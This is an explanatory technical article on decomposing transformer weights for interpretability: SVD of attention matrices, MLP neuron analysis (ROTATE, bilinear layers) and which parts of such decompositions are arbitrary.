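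The same thing happened in a larger model with 100 features in 50 dimensions. The researchers gave the head 20 pairs to match, and all 40 features lined up with singular vectors. The pairs that mattered most for attention had the largest singular values. In a smaller run with four pairs, the most important pair settled first. The second pair's query-side singular vector kept moving until about step 4,000, when the corresponding feature abruptly shifted towards being perpendicular to the first.

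#### The alignment theorem

Theorem 1 gives the trained QK matrix for a head with one pair of features to match. Let x_1 be the feature in the attending token and y_1 the feature in the attended token. Let X be the matrix whose columns are all the features that attending tokens can contain, and Y the same for attended tokens. The matrices Σ_X = XX^T and Σ_Y = YY^T then describe how these features are spread over the space. The result is

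W_Q^T W_K = α (Σ_X^(−1) x_1)(Σ_Y^(−1) y_1)^T,

where α is a positive number that sets the strength of the attention. This matrix has rank one. Its left singular vector points along Σ_X^(−1) x_1 and its right one along Σ_Y^(−1) y_1. In other words, the singular vectors are the features after covariance whitening, a correction that plays down directions where many features crowd together.

To see what the correction does in two dimensions, suppose attending tokens contain only the features x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0.6, 0.8). Then Σ_X has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and Σ_X^(−1) x_1 is (1, −0.75), which becomes (0.8, −0.6) when scaled to length one. This vector's dot product with x_2 is zero, so it detects the first feature without interference from the second. But its cosine similarity with x_1 is only 0.8, so treating the singular vector as the feature itself would give a direction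 that is off by 37 degrees. Multiplying the vector by Σ_X recovers the direction of x_1, but that requires knowing how all the features are spread.

If the features are spread equally in all directions (the isotropic case), Σ_X is a multiple of the identity matrix. Whitening then changes only the length of x_1, and the singular vector matches the feature exactly. The ten pairs of opposite directions in the toy model are isotropic.

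The theorem assumes the whitened directions instead of deriving them from training. Ideally, the head would respond to x_1 and ignore every other feature, but a linear detector generally can't do this when there are more features than dimensions. The proof instead has the head learn to imitate a second head that already uses the whitened directions, and shows that the imitation will be exact. This target is a natural choice because it comes closest to the ideal detector in the least-squares sense, but training a real model might produce different directions.

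The ideal detector does exist if x_1 is perpendicular to all the other features, and features in the toy model did move into this position. Another of the paper's theorems covers a simplified version of this process, in which the QK matrix is fixed and overlap between two features is penalized. The overlap then disappears if the head can perform equally well without it. In the toy model, the penalty comes from having to reconstruct the features. A language model doesn't have to reconstruct its features, but its later layers may create a similar pressure because they need to tell features apart.

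#### Uneven features

Features in real models are anisotropic, meaning they crowd into some directions. The researchers measured this in GPT-2, using SAE directions as a stand-in for the true features. On their scale, 0 is a perfectly even spread, and 10 means the most crowded direction has 11 times its even share. GPT-2's layers ranged from 10 to 55. When both sides are equally uneven, the paper's theorem for uneven features guarantees a match only for values below about 0.11, so it doesn't cover GPT-2.

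The researchers ran an experiment in the range that the theorem does not cover. They fixed the toy model's features, stretched them along one random direction by amounts up to 50, and trained only the head. Even when the stretch was near the maximum observed in GPT-2, the mean cosine similarity between the features and their closest singular vectors was above 0.75. Multiplying the singular vectors by Σ_X brought them considerably closer to the features.

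A cosine of 0.75 is weaker evidence of a match in this toy head than it would be in a real model. The head had ten singular vectors in a ten-dimensional space, so even a random direction would have a similarity of about 0.6 with the closest of them. The experiment also stretched the features along only one direction, while real features may be concentrated along several. Still, it shows that strong unevenness doesn't necessarily destroy the match, at least when the head has few pairs to handle. Having more features than the head has dimensions is a separate problem.

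### Tests in trained models

Nobody has a list of a real model's features to compare with its singular vectors, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory instead. If features match singular vectors and only a few relevant features are present, relative attention should come from only a few terms.

They measured how evenly the terms c_i contribute:

S = (mean of |c_i|)² / mean of c_i².

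S is 1 if all n terms have the same size and 1/n if only one term is nonzero. In the example with "Mary", S is 0.67 for the raw score and 0.33 for relative attention, the lowest possible value with three terms.

The main test used Pythia-160M because its developers published copies of the model from many stages of training. The researchers ran each copy on one sentence about Simon and Andrew and examined 12 heads known to take part in indirect object identification. S fell during training, much as it had in the toy model. By the end, one to four directions were typically enough to rebuild the relative attention, though some heads were clearly less sparse than others. In the fully trained GPT-2 small, tested on 128 sentences, a few directions were also enough in most cases.

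A small number of directions is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few terms can be enough to reach the total even when the decomposition has no special structure. If 64 terms were random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their sum would typically be between about -8 and 8, and the five largest would usually add up to more than 8.

Better evidence comes from a control experiment in which the singular vectors were randomly rotated while the singular values stayed the same. S no longer fell during training, so a few dominant singular values can't explain the sparsity. Some of the largest contributions also came from directions with small singular values. The learned directions must be related to the vectors that reach the head in a way that random ones are not. But the rotation changes the QK matrix and its attention scores, so the control doesn't test whether another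 way of splitting the original matrix would produce equally sparse or sparser terms.

Sparsity also doesn't prove that the directions are features. Franco and colleagues mention that some singular vectors may instead follow directions in which many features cluster, and so reflect what those features have in common. A direction could also combine several features that happen to occur together in the test sentence, and a single sentence isn't enough to separate them. The researchers cite earlier studies that found such directions interpretable and showed that changing them affects the model. These findings support using singular vectors as candidate features, but most of those studies chose their directions from the SVD, so they can't show how many features the SVD misses.

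### Biases and rotary position embeddings

W_Q^T W_K leaves out the biases that GPT-2 adds to each query and key. With them, the score is

(W_Q x_s + b_Q)^T (W_K x_t + b_K).

With query and key biases, the attention score is the usual QK term plus three others. Two of them, x_s^T W_Q^T b_K and b_Q^T b_K, are the same for every token that could be attended to, so they cancel in the softmax. The third, b_Q^T W_K x_t, gives some tokens higher scores than others, whichever token is attending.

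In 2024, Franco and Crovella handled all of these by appending a 1 to each token's vector, as Ahmad and colleagues do, and enlarging the QK matrix to match. This gives the exact score but changes the singular vectors, partly because of terms that have no effect on attention. ACC++ leaves the QK matrix unchanged and adds W_Q^+ b_Q to the attending token's vector and W_K^+ b_K to the attended token's vector, where W_Q^+ and W_K^+ are pseudoinverses. Multiplying by W_Q turns W_Q^+ b_Q back into b_Q, so the score is again exact.

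Rotary position embeddings cause a more serious problem, because the QK matrix then differs with the distance between the tokens. If R_s and R_t are the rotations at positions s and t, the score is

x_s^T W_Q^T R_s^T R_t W_K x_t.

When a head rotates its queries and keys by position, W_Q^T W_K gives exact attention scores only at distance 0 and can be misleading at other distances. For example, suppose a head has two-dimensional queries and keys that rotate by 90 degrees per position. If a query and a key are both (1, 0) before the rotation, their score is 1 at distance 0, 0 at distance 1, and −1 at distance 2.

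The numbers in a query or key rotate in pairs at very different speeds. Pairs that rotate slowly barely change over short distances, so the distance-zero matrix describes them well. In a toy model with 16 positions, Franco and colleagues found that features whose effect didn't depend on position ended up in the slow pairs. Two features whose joint effect did depend on position used the pair that rotated at the matching speed. Both kinds of feature still lined up with the singular vectors of W_Q^T W_K. The researchers call the study preliminary. Sanyal and colleagues, who decomposed the same matrix in Llama 2, call it a "diagnostic proxy" for the real interaction.

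ACC++ gets exact scores from one matrix by moving the rotation into the token vectors. It replaces x_s with W_Q^+ R_s W_Q x_s and does the same on the key side. Multiplying by W_Q then gives R_s W_Q x_s, the correctly rotated query. One SVD per head is enough for all positions, but the directions become harder to interpret. A singular vector u_i now applies to the transformed vector, so it corresponds to a different direction in the residual stream at each position, which a token list made from u_i itself would ignore.

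Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix. The key-side singular vectors of these heads all lie in the same subspace, so the similarity between key directions within a group partly results from the architecture.

Even a set of matrices covering every distance would miss some effects of position. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) shows that attention in rotary models also depends on a token's absolute position in the text. One cause is that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so softmax divides attention among more candidates later in the text. The other is that the first token can attend only to itself, so the rest of the text does not affect its residual stream, and some later heads respond to the result.

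## What can these decompositions say about MLP layers?

An MLP layer has no equivalent of a head's OV matrix, because the function f in W_out f(W_in x) acts on each hidden neuron separately. The product W_out W_in would describe the layer only if f were the identity.

A layer with two neurons shows the problem. Let f be the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Let W_in have rows (2, 1) and (2, −1), and let W_out be the single row (1, −1), so the layer subtracts the second neuron's activation from the first's. The product W_out W_in is then (0, 2), as if the layer's output were always twice the second coordinate of its input, whatever the first coordinate was.

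| Input | Neurons before ReLU | Neurons after ReLU | Output | Output without ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, −3) | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 |

The first coordinate doesn't appear in the product at all, yet it controls how much of the second gets through.

An SVD of W_in has the same limitation. Its first term reads the input direction (1, 0) and raises both neurons equally. Its second term reads (0, 1), raising the first neuron and lowering the second. W_out responds only to the difference between the neurons, so matching the two matrices would connect W_out to the second term and discard the first. But ReLU acts on each neuron's total, to which both terms contribute, rather than on each term separately.

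This is also why the neurons, unlike the residual stream, have preferred coordinates. Suppose we rotate the neuron side of both matrices so that W_in has rows (2√2, 0) and (0, √2) and W_out is (0, √2). The product (0, 2), the singular values and all the stream-side singular vectors stay the same, but the layer now outputs 2 for all three inputs in the table. Two layers can therefore have the same product, singular values and stream-side singular vectors and still compute different functions.

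### Reading only the stream side

The simplest approach is to decompose W_in and W_out separately and ignore the patterns across neurons. The 2022 study of GPT-2 did this and found that most directions in late layers had a recognisable theme.

Each half of this analysis is sound. The read directions of W_in show what the neurons' inputs depend on. The decomposition of W_out describes the layer's output exactly, because nothing nonlinear comes between W_out and the stream. If h is the vector of neuron activations, the layer writes Σ_i σ_i (v_i · h) u_i. But the two decompositions don't show which read directions lead to which write directions. For example, W_in could have a read direction for courts and W_out a write direction for prisons without the first leading to the second.

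The SVD of W_in also rules out fewer input directions than the SVD of a head's weights, because W_in has no 64-dimensional bottleneck. If W_in reads the whole residual stream, its input singular vectors are just a complete set of perpendicular axes for the stream, sorted by gain.

Ahmad and colleagues also decompose the two MLP matrices of GPT-2 small separately. They multiply each term by a learned number between 0 and 1, so a term with a multiplier near 0 contributes little. Turning down a term in W_out reduces only that term's contribution to the output. In W_in, the effect depends on what the other terms contribute to the same neurons, as in the table above.

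### Neurons as keys and values

Another response is to keep the neurons as the units. Let k_j be row j of W_in and w_j be column j of W_out. Then

MLP(x) = Σ_j f(k_j · x) w_j.

This sum over neurons is exact because f acts on each neuron separately. It resembles an SVD, since each term detects one direction and writes another. But a GPT-2 small layer has 3,072 terms instead of 768, their directions aren't perpendicular, and the strength of each term passes through f.

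Mor Geva and colleagues introduced this view in 2021 in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. The key k_j determines when neuron j responds, and the value w_j is what the neuron then adds to the residual stream. In a 2022 paper, they described each value as an update that promotes a small set of related tokens, which one can list by projecting w_j onto the vocabulary. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) build on this work in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, but note that most neurons mix several concepts.

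The severity of the mixing depends on the layer and on the criteria used to interpret a neuron. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) analyzed the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small and identified roles for 27 neurons. Five push the prediction towards function words such as "the", ten suppress wrong candidates, five detect structural boundaries, and seven each track a different linguistic property. The layer's knowledge remained entangled across roughly 3,040 other neurons, so fewer than 1% of the layer's neurons had a readable role.

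Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features, and used neurons to trace circuits. The two results are compatible because a circuit can involve few neurons on a given input even if each of those neurons does something else on other inputs. But anyone reading the weights without an input has to account for all of a neuron's uses at once.

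### Detector–effector units

In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (ICML 2026), Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak tried to describe how an MLP layer turns inputs into outputs while still using the SVD. They split the MLP matrices into rank-one parts called detector–effector units. In each unit, a singular vector detects an input pattern and controls the strength of a coupled vector, the effector, which carries the meaning of the output. They then used Subspace Contribution Analysis, which measures how much individual units contribute directly to the model's predictions, to identify the dominant pathways in models across the GPT-2 family.

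The SVD of a single matrix couples each input direction v_i to an output direction u_i with a fixed gain σ_i. An MLP layer has no such fixed gain between W_in and W_out because of the nonlinearity between them. In the two-neuron layer, the read direction (0, 1) and the layer's output are the obvious detector and effector, but the gain between them is 2, 1 or 0 depending on the other coordinate. Any coupling across the nonlinearity must therefore either depend on the input or be some kind of average.

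Contributions are easier to define on the output side. If we ignore the final normalisation, term i of W_out changes the logit of token t by

σ_i (v_i · h)(r_t · u_i),

where r_t is the token's row in W_U. These amounts add up exactly to the layer's direct effect on the logit. However, h comes from running the model, so they describe one input at a time. They also leave out whatever later layers do with the direction.

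### Gated MLPs

GPT-2's type of MLP is no longer the usual one. Llama, Gemma and many other current models use gated MLPs, which have a third matrix:

MLP(x) = W_out (f(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_in x)).

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each neuron now reads the stream twice, and its activation is f(g_j · x)(k_j · x), where g_j is row j of W_gate. If f(g_j · x) is close to zero, the value of k_j · x hardly matters.

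Decomposing each matrix separately therefore gives three lists of directions instead of two, and the list for W_in is the hardest to trust. Manvi and Tajreen tested whether directions from each matrix in Gemma-2-2B account for more of what the layer computes on ordinary text than random directions do. Directions from the raw W_in failed this test, but directions from an adjusted W_in passed it in all 26 layers. The adjustment was mainly to multiply each neuron's row by the average value of its gate.

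That fix uses averages from running text through the model, so the result no longer depends on weights alone, and an average can't show which neurons' gates open together. The adjusted matrix also had to meet lower thresholds than the others, and the procedure kept the best passing result from several variants. Still, the raw matrix's failure suggests that a large singular value in W_in can come from neurons whose gates are nearly always shut.

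In the key-value view, each value in a gated layer has two keys, and the activation can have either sign. A GPT-2 neuron's activation never falls much below zero, so the neuron can essentially only add w_j. A gated neuron can also subtract w_j, which promotes the tokens at the bottom of the list instead of the top.

Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B can have a positive or negative activation. Avrahamy and colleagues found an activation of 2.76 on computer code with comparisons and minus signs, and −4.53 on "it wasn't until 1817". In the second case, "until" opens the gate, and k_j · x is −2.25, which makes the activation negative. When the activation is positive, the neuron promotes words at the top of its token list, such as "negative" and "positive". When it is negative, the neuron promotes words at the bottom, such as "wasn't", "until" and "waiting", which an analyst who read only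 the top would miss.

The same difficulty applies to detector–effector units, since a detector in W_in can't have an effect without a matching signal in W_gate. The GPT-2 models in Xue and Andrzejak's experiments have no gates, so the results don't show how well these units would work in a gated model.

### Splitting a neuron by its token scores

An SVD can't separate the concepts mixed in one neuron, because the neuron's weight vector is a matrix with one row, and its only read direction is the row itself. Avrahamy and colleagues use the vocabulary instead. Their method, ROTATE, searches for directions close to the weight vector that strongly affect a few tokens and hardly affect the rest.

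They measure this with kurtosis. If z is the list of token scores W_U v, with mean μ and standard deviation s, then

Kurt(z) = mean of ((z − μ)/s)⁴ − 3.

A bell-shaped distribution has a kurtosis of 0. With 1,000 tokens, a direction that gives one token a score of 1 and all others 0 has a kurtosis of 995. If ten tokens score 1, the kurtosis is 95.

Some evidence suggests that kurtosis can identify neurons with one clear meaning. Earlier researchers had found such neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. The median kurtosis of these neurons was higher than that of 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. In another OLMo model, kurtosis started near zero and rose sharply early in training, mostly in the middle and final layers.

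For a neuron vector w, ROTATE minimises

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(W_U v)) + 1 − cos(v, w).

The first part rewards high kurtosis, and the rest penalises moving away from w. The vector v is a reflection of w, v = w − 2(h · w)h / |h|², and the method adjusts h. A reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length, so in effect the method searches all of these. Adding a second reflection, which makes the transformation a rotation, changed almost nothing.

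One search yields one direction, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel. To find more, they proceed as follows:

1. Start from a random h and adjust it until L stops improving, for at most 3,000 steps.
2. Save the resulting v as a channel.
3. Find the tokens whose scores lie more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean, and set their scores to zero in all later searches.
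4. Return to the original w and search again, up to 50 times.

Without the masking in step 3, nearly every search finds the same channel. In a test with 20 searches per neuron, the channels accounted for 19% of the weight vector's length without masking and 78% with it. Subtracting each channel from w, as many similar methods do, worked less well than masking. The method also masks glitch tokens from the start, because their unusual vectors produce high kurtosis by themselves.

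#### Do the channels describe the neuron?

Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels of 100 random neurons in each of two layers of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. A language model described each channel of a gate vector from the channel's top tokens and the texts that activated it most, so this labelling requires data even though finding the channels does not.

In the faithfulness test, a language model wrote 40 sentences that fit a channel's description and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the neuron responded significantly more strongly to the sentences that fit. In the completeness test, another model saw a text that activated the neuron and had to pick the description of the best-matching channel from five options, so guessing would score 0.20.

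| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness: SAE, existing labels | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness: SAE, new labels | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness: random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness: ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness: SAE, existing labels | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
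| Completeness: SAE, new labels | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

ROTATE did better than the SAEs in every comparison, including when both sets of labels came from the same procedure. However, these SAEs were trained on the residual stream, not on individual neurons. Avrahamy and colleagues adapted them by taking the 15 features most similar to each neuron's vector. ROTATE had up to 50 channels per neuron, which may have made it easier to find a good match for each text.

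A faithfulness score of 0.46 also means that more than half the channels failed. Passing is weak evidence for any one channel, because the random baseline passed 17–25% of the time, far more than the 5% expected by chance at the significance threshold used.

Two comparisons suggest that the search itself matters, and that neither high kurtosis nor the raw token list is enough alone. FastICA, a standard method that also maximises kurtosis, was used to extract components from the embeddings of the tokens most and least similar to the neuron's vector. It scored 0.25 for faithfulness and 0.18 for completeness on Gemma, no better than chance. Dividing the neuron's token list into groups of 50 did even worse, scoring 0.10 and 0.04.

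It's less clear that all the channels were in the neuron to begin with. In a sample of Gemma neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the neuron's top 200, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as a sign that ROTATE finds concepts that ordinary vocabulary projection misses. But tokens picked at random would have a median rank of about 128,000, so the neuron as a whole may have had little association with many of these tokens. A high-kurtosis direction exists near almost any token's vector, and ROTATE could drift towards such a direction because it must avoid tokens it has already used. Four runs with different random starts found very similar channels, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.9, but they could all share the same error. Running ROTATE on random vectors in place of neurons would help to settle whether the channels come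 from the neurons or from the search.

Avrahamy and colleagues got better evidence by removing channels. When they removed a channel from a gate vector, the neuron's activation fell towards zero on texts that matched the channel and barely changed on others. Some of this effect is due to the setup, because they matched each text to the channel with the largest dot product. They also had the model describe a neuron's output vector in words. Removing a channel made its tokens 87–90% less frequent in the descriptions, while removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent.

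ROTATE is slower than an SVD, taking about 3.8 hours per layer of Gemma-2-2B on one high-end GPU. It also handles gating only partly, because it splits g_j, k_j and w_j separately. To explain neuron 9005, Avrahamy and colleagues themselves had to combine the three sets of channels and check them against real inputs. Neurons that track position or regulate the model's confidence can work in directions unrelated to any word, which ROTATE can't describe.

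### Bilinear layers

Removing the activation function f from a gated MLP leaves a bilinear layer, W_out ((W_gate x) ⊙ (W_in x)), whose computation can be decomposed exactly. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025) analysed such layers in small image and language models.

To see how it works, choose an output direction u and ask how much the layer writes along it. Neuron j contributes (u · w_j)(g_j · x)(k_j · x), so the total is

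u · MLP(x) = x^T Q x, where Q = Σ_j (u · w_j) g_j k_j^T.

A QK matrix compares two different tokens, but here the same x appears on both sides. Replacing Q with the average of Q and its transpose therefore changes nothing, since x^T Q x and x^T Q^T x are the same number. The averaged matrix is symmetric, so it has real eigenvalues λ_i and perpendicular eigenvectors e_i, and

u · MLP(x) = Σ_i λ_i (e_i · x)².

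This formula has no terms for individual neurons. Each term projects the input onto one eigenvector, squares the result, and raises or lowers the output by an amount that depends on λ_i. The formula has no cross terms, so the eigenvectors contribute independently, unlike the terms of an SVD of W_in. Because the symmetric matrix's singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, keeping the eigenvalues that are largest in absolute value, with their eigenvectors, also gives the best approximation of a given rank.

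For example, a single neuron with g = (1, 0) and k = (0, 1) that writes along u with strength 1 multiplies the two coordinates of x, so its output is nonzero only when both are nonzero. The symmetric Q has eigenvalues ½ and −½, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. For the input (1, 0), the two eigenvectors contribute ¼ and −¼, which cancel. For (1, 1), the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0.

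#### Digits, clothes and negation

Pearce and colleagues trained a network with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits, and used each digit's row of the output matrix as u. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues detected the horizontal stroke at the top in different positions, and the next two detected the lower part. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues responded to signs of other digits, such as an upward curve at the top right. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Separately trained networks of the same size had similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8–0.9.

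For pictures of clothing, the eigenvectors detected important edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. When the digit model was trained without added noise, its eigenvectors focused on odd pixels near the edge of the image. Without running the network, the researchers could use this flaw to construct masks that caused misclassifications.

In one case, Pearce and colleagues could check their result against a known answer. The case was a puzzle in which a network labels an image "true" if it resembles either a secret picture of a 1 or the picture's negative. Other researchers had solved the puzzle for the original network, using considerable effort, knowledge of the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear version and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the secret picture. One eigenvector is enough because squaring gives the same result for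 a picture and its negative.

Language models have no short list of outputs like the ten digits, so the researchers used SAE features as output directions. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one feature becomes active after words like "not" and raises the probability of positive words such as "good". Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. This is close to the pattern in the multiplication example and works the same way. A feature that predicts negative words activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. If a negation is also present, the positive eigenvector contributes more, so "not bad" raises the probability of "good". The activation computed from two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation.

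Pearce and colleagues chose this example for its clarity, but they also looked at many features in this model and two larger ones with 162 and 335 million parameters. When a feature was active, a single eigenvector predicted its strength with an average correlation of around 0.65. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features.

These figures depend on the SAE as well as the model. Training an SAE 16 times as long raised the mean correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although the SAE's reconstruction error hardly changed. The eigendecomposition is exact for any chosen direction, but it is simple only if the direction is a good one, and finding a good direction in a deep model still requires activations. An SVD of the layer's whole three-way table of weights can supply output directions without data. In the digit network, the leading direction separated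 digits with a strong vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from those with a strong horizontal line, especially 5.

Pearce and colleagues also warn that, because eigenvectors have to be perpendicular, an eigenvector may not have a single meaning, particularly when many eigenvalues are large. They suggest learning a sparse set of parts instead. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has similarly learned to split ordinary weights into simpler pieces, using the matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model.

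#### The cost of changing the architecture

Removing f makes a model slightly worse. Trained on the same data, the six-layer story model reached a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, the gated design that Llama uses. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less training. Bilinear layers run a little faster, so with equal training time the gap narrowed to 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.336 for SwiGLU.

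Further training can also make an existing gated model bilinear. SwiGLU's gate function is f(z) = z · sigmoid(βz), normally with β = 1. At β = 0, the sigmoid is always ½, so the function is z/2 and the layer is bilinear. Pearce and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 120 million tokens while gradually lowering β to 0, then on another 280 million tokens. The converted model ended with a loss of 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy that received the same training with its gates unchanged. It therefore gives the correct next token about 5% less probability on average (as a geometric mean). The gap was still closing when training stopped. However, the eigenvectors of a converted model describe its new weights, and the original may have computed the same outputs in a different way.

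## Which parts of a decomposition are arbitrary?

An SVD program returns one list of directions for each matrix, but other lists may describe the same network equally well. If the network behaves identically under two descriptions, the differences between them carry no information about the network. Some differences are trivial, such as a flipped sign. Others change the directions themselves, and therefore the words an analyst reads from them.

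### Signs

Flipping the signs of both u_i and v_i leaves σ_i u_i v_i^T unchanged, but flipping only one negates the term. Suppose a term reads and writes the direction for "cat", so attending to "cat" raises its logit. If only u_i changes sign, the term appears to lower that logit instead. This mistake can happen when someone computes the read directions from M^T M and the write directions from M M^T, because the signs from the two calculations are independent.

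The signs a program picks for singular vectors carry no information. In *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition* (2007), Bro, Acar and Kolda decomposed one small matrix with two standard MATLAB functions, and the two results had opposite signs for the first three pairs of vectors. One of the functions has a random component, so its signs may differ between two runs on the same matrix. According to PyTorch's documentation, *torch.linalg.svd* may return different singular vectors on different hardware or software.

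A common fix is to make the largest entry of each vector positive, which gives reproducible signs but not meaningful ones. Bro and colleagues instead make each vector point the same way as most of the data it represents. For a vector u_k and the columns m_j of the matrix, they compute

s = Σ_j sign(u_k · m_j) (u_k · m_j)²

and reverse u_k if s is negative. They do the same for v_k with the rows. If the two sides disagree, the side with the larger absolute sum decides, so the pair still flips together. When the sums are close to zero, the data point equally in both directions and the sign stays arbitrary.

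This rule doesn't work well for weights. The dot product u_k · m_j equals σ_k times the jth entry of v_k, so the rule depends only on whether the positive or the negative entries of v_k contribute more to its length. That makes sense if each column is an observation, such as a photograph, but each column of an OV matrix corresponds to a single residual stream coordinate, which means nothing on its own. One could instead apply the rule to the dot products of v_k with token embeddings, or with residual stream vectors from real text. The positive end would then be the one that inputs activate more strongly overall.

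The negative end of a singular direction can matter as much as the positive end, because an input along −v_i makes the term σ_i u_i v_iᵀ write along −u_i. In the 2022 study of GPT-2 medium, head 3 in layer 22 had a direction with words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. The researchers suggested that the two can share a direction because they seldom occur together and so rarely interfere. When they searched the weights for fire-related words, they also found directions for ice and rain with strongly negative similarity, which a search that kept only positive matches would have missed.

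However, opposite ends need not have opposite meanings. In Franco and colleagues' toy model without an attention head, features formed opposite pairs only because this saved space.

### Equal and nearly equal singular values

If two terms have the same singular value, we can turn both pairs of vectors by any angle θ:

u_1' = cos θ u_1 + sin θ u_2,  u_2' = −sin θ u_1 + cos θ u_2,

and likewise for v_1 and v_2. The new vectors are still perpendicular, and u_1' v_1'^T + u_2' v_2'^T equals u_1 v_1^T + u_2 v_2^T. The matrix therefore determines the plane on each side and how one plane maps to the other, but not the individual directions. If one pair concerned fire and the other law, a turn of 45 degrees would produce two directions that each mix fire with law, and both versions would be correct decompositions.

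Exact ties are very unlikely in trained weights, but near-ties cause a similar problem, because a small change to the matrix can then turn the vectors a long way. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far. In the version by Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, adding a symmetric matrix E to a symmetric matrix turns an eigenvector by an angle θ with

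sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / gap.

Here ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E, and the gap is the distance from the eigenvector's own eigenvalue to the nearest other one in the original matrix. Yu and colleagues also extend a related result by Wedin to the singular vectors of any matrix:

sin θ ≤ 2(2σ_1 + ‖E‖)‖E‖ / min(σ_{i−1}² − σ_i², σ_i² − σ_{i+1}²).

For example, a matrix with 10 and 9.9 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the two coordinate axes as its singular vectors. Replacing both zeros with 0.1 turns these vectors by an angle θ with tan 2θ = 2 × 0.1 / (10 − 9.9) = 2, so θ is about 32 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 10 and 5, the same change turns the vectors by only about 1 degree.

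In a discussion of the 2022 study, the researchers judged that no two neighbouring singular values of one OV matrix were close enough to cause much instability. A reader had pointed out that the individual vectors would be largely arbitrary if the singular values were nearly all equal, as the study's plot seemed to show. The researchers replied that the plot was misleading because its axis extended down to the near-zero values beyond the 64th, which made the first 64 look flat. When they redrew it, those 64 fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6.

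An exponential decline still leaves fairly small gaps between values. If 64 values fell from 10 to 0.6 by a constant ratio, each would be about 4% smaller than the one before. The middle two columns of the table show the gap and the turn when both off-diagonal entries become 0.1, for the two examples above and for the first and last pairs of values in this hypothetical head.

| Singular values | Gap | Turn | Largest turn the Davis–Kahan bound allows |
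|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 5 | 1° | 2° |
| 10 and 9.56 (first pair) | 0.44 | 12° | 27° |
| 10 and 9.9 | 0.1 | 32° | no limit |
| 0.63 and 0.60 (last pair) | 0.027 | 41° | no limit |

The leading directions are the most stable because stability depends on the absolute gap between neighboring values, not the percentage gap. In the real head, the first few values fell even faster than exponentially, which makes its leading directions even more stable. The token lists of its last directions are much less reliable.

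How much this matters depends on the size of the change. Rounding errors in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic are around one part in ten million, so recomputing the SVD of the same weights should give nearly the same vectors apart from their signs. A more serious question is whether slightly different training would have produced the same vectors. The theorem bounds the worst case, and *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) gives tighter bounds for changes that are not strongly correlated with the matrix. Changes from training may not meet this condition, since similar inputs shape both the matrix and its later updates.

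The evidence so far differs between fine-tuning and training from scratch. Gentile and colleagues found that CLIP's singular vectors stayed largely the same after fine-tuning. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) compared two sets of word vectors trained separately on the Russian Wikipedia with the same settings. The two sets had almost the same singular values, but many components had singular values so close together that, according to the paper, those components could not be determined uniquely with high confidence.

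### Splitting a head into factors

For any invertible 64-by-64 matrix A, replacing W_V with A W_V and W_O with W_O A^(−1) doesn't change what the head computes, but it can change the singular vectors of W_V and W_O. Suppose a head with two-dimensional values copies its input, with W_V and W_O both equal to the identity matrix. If A is diagonal with entries 5 and 1, the new W_V seems to read mainly the first coordinate and the new W_O seems to write mainly the second, even though the head still copies both equally. Decomposing the product W_O W_V avoids this mistake because A cancels out of it.

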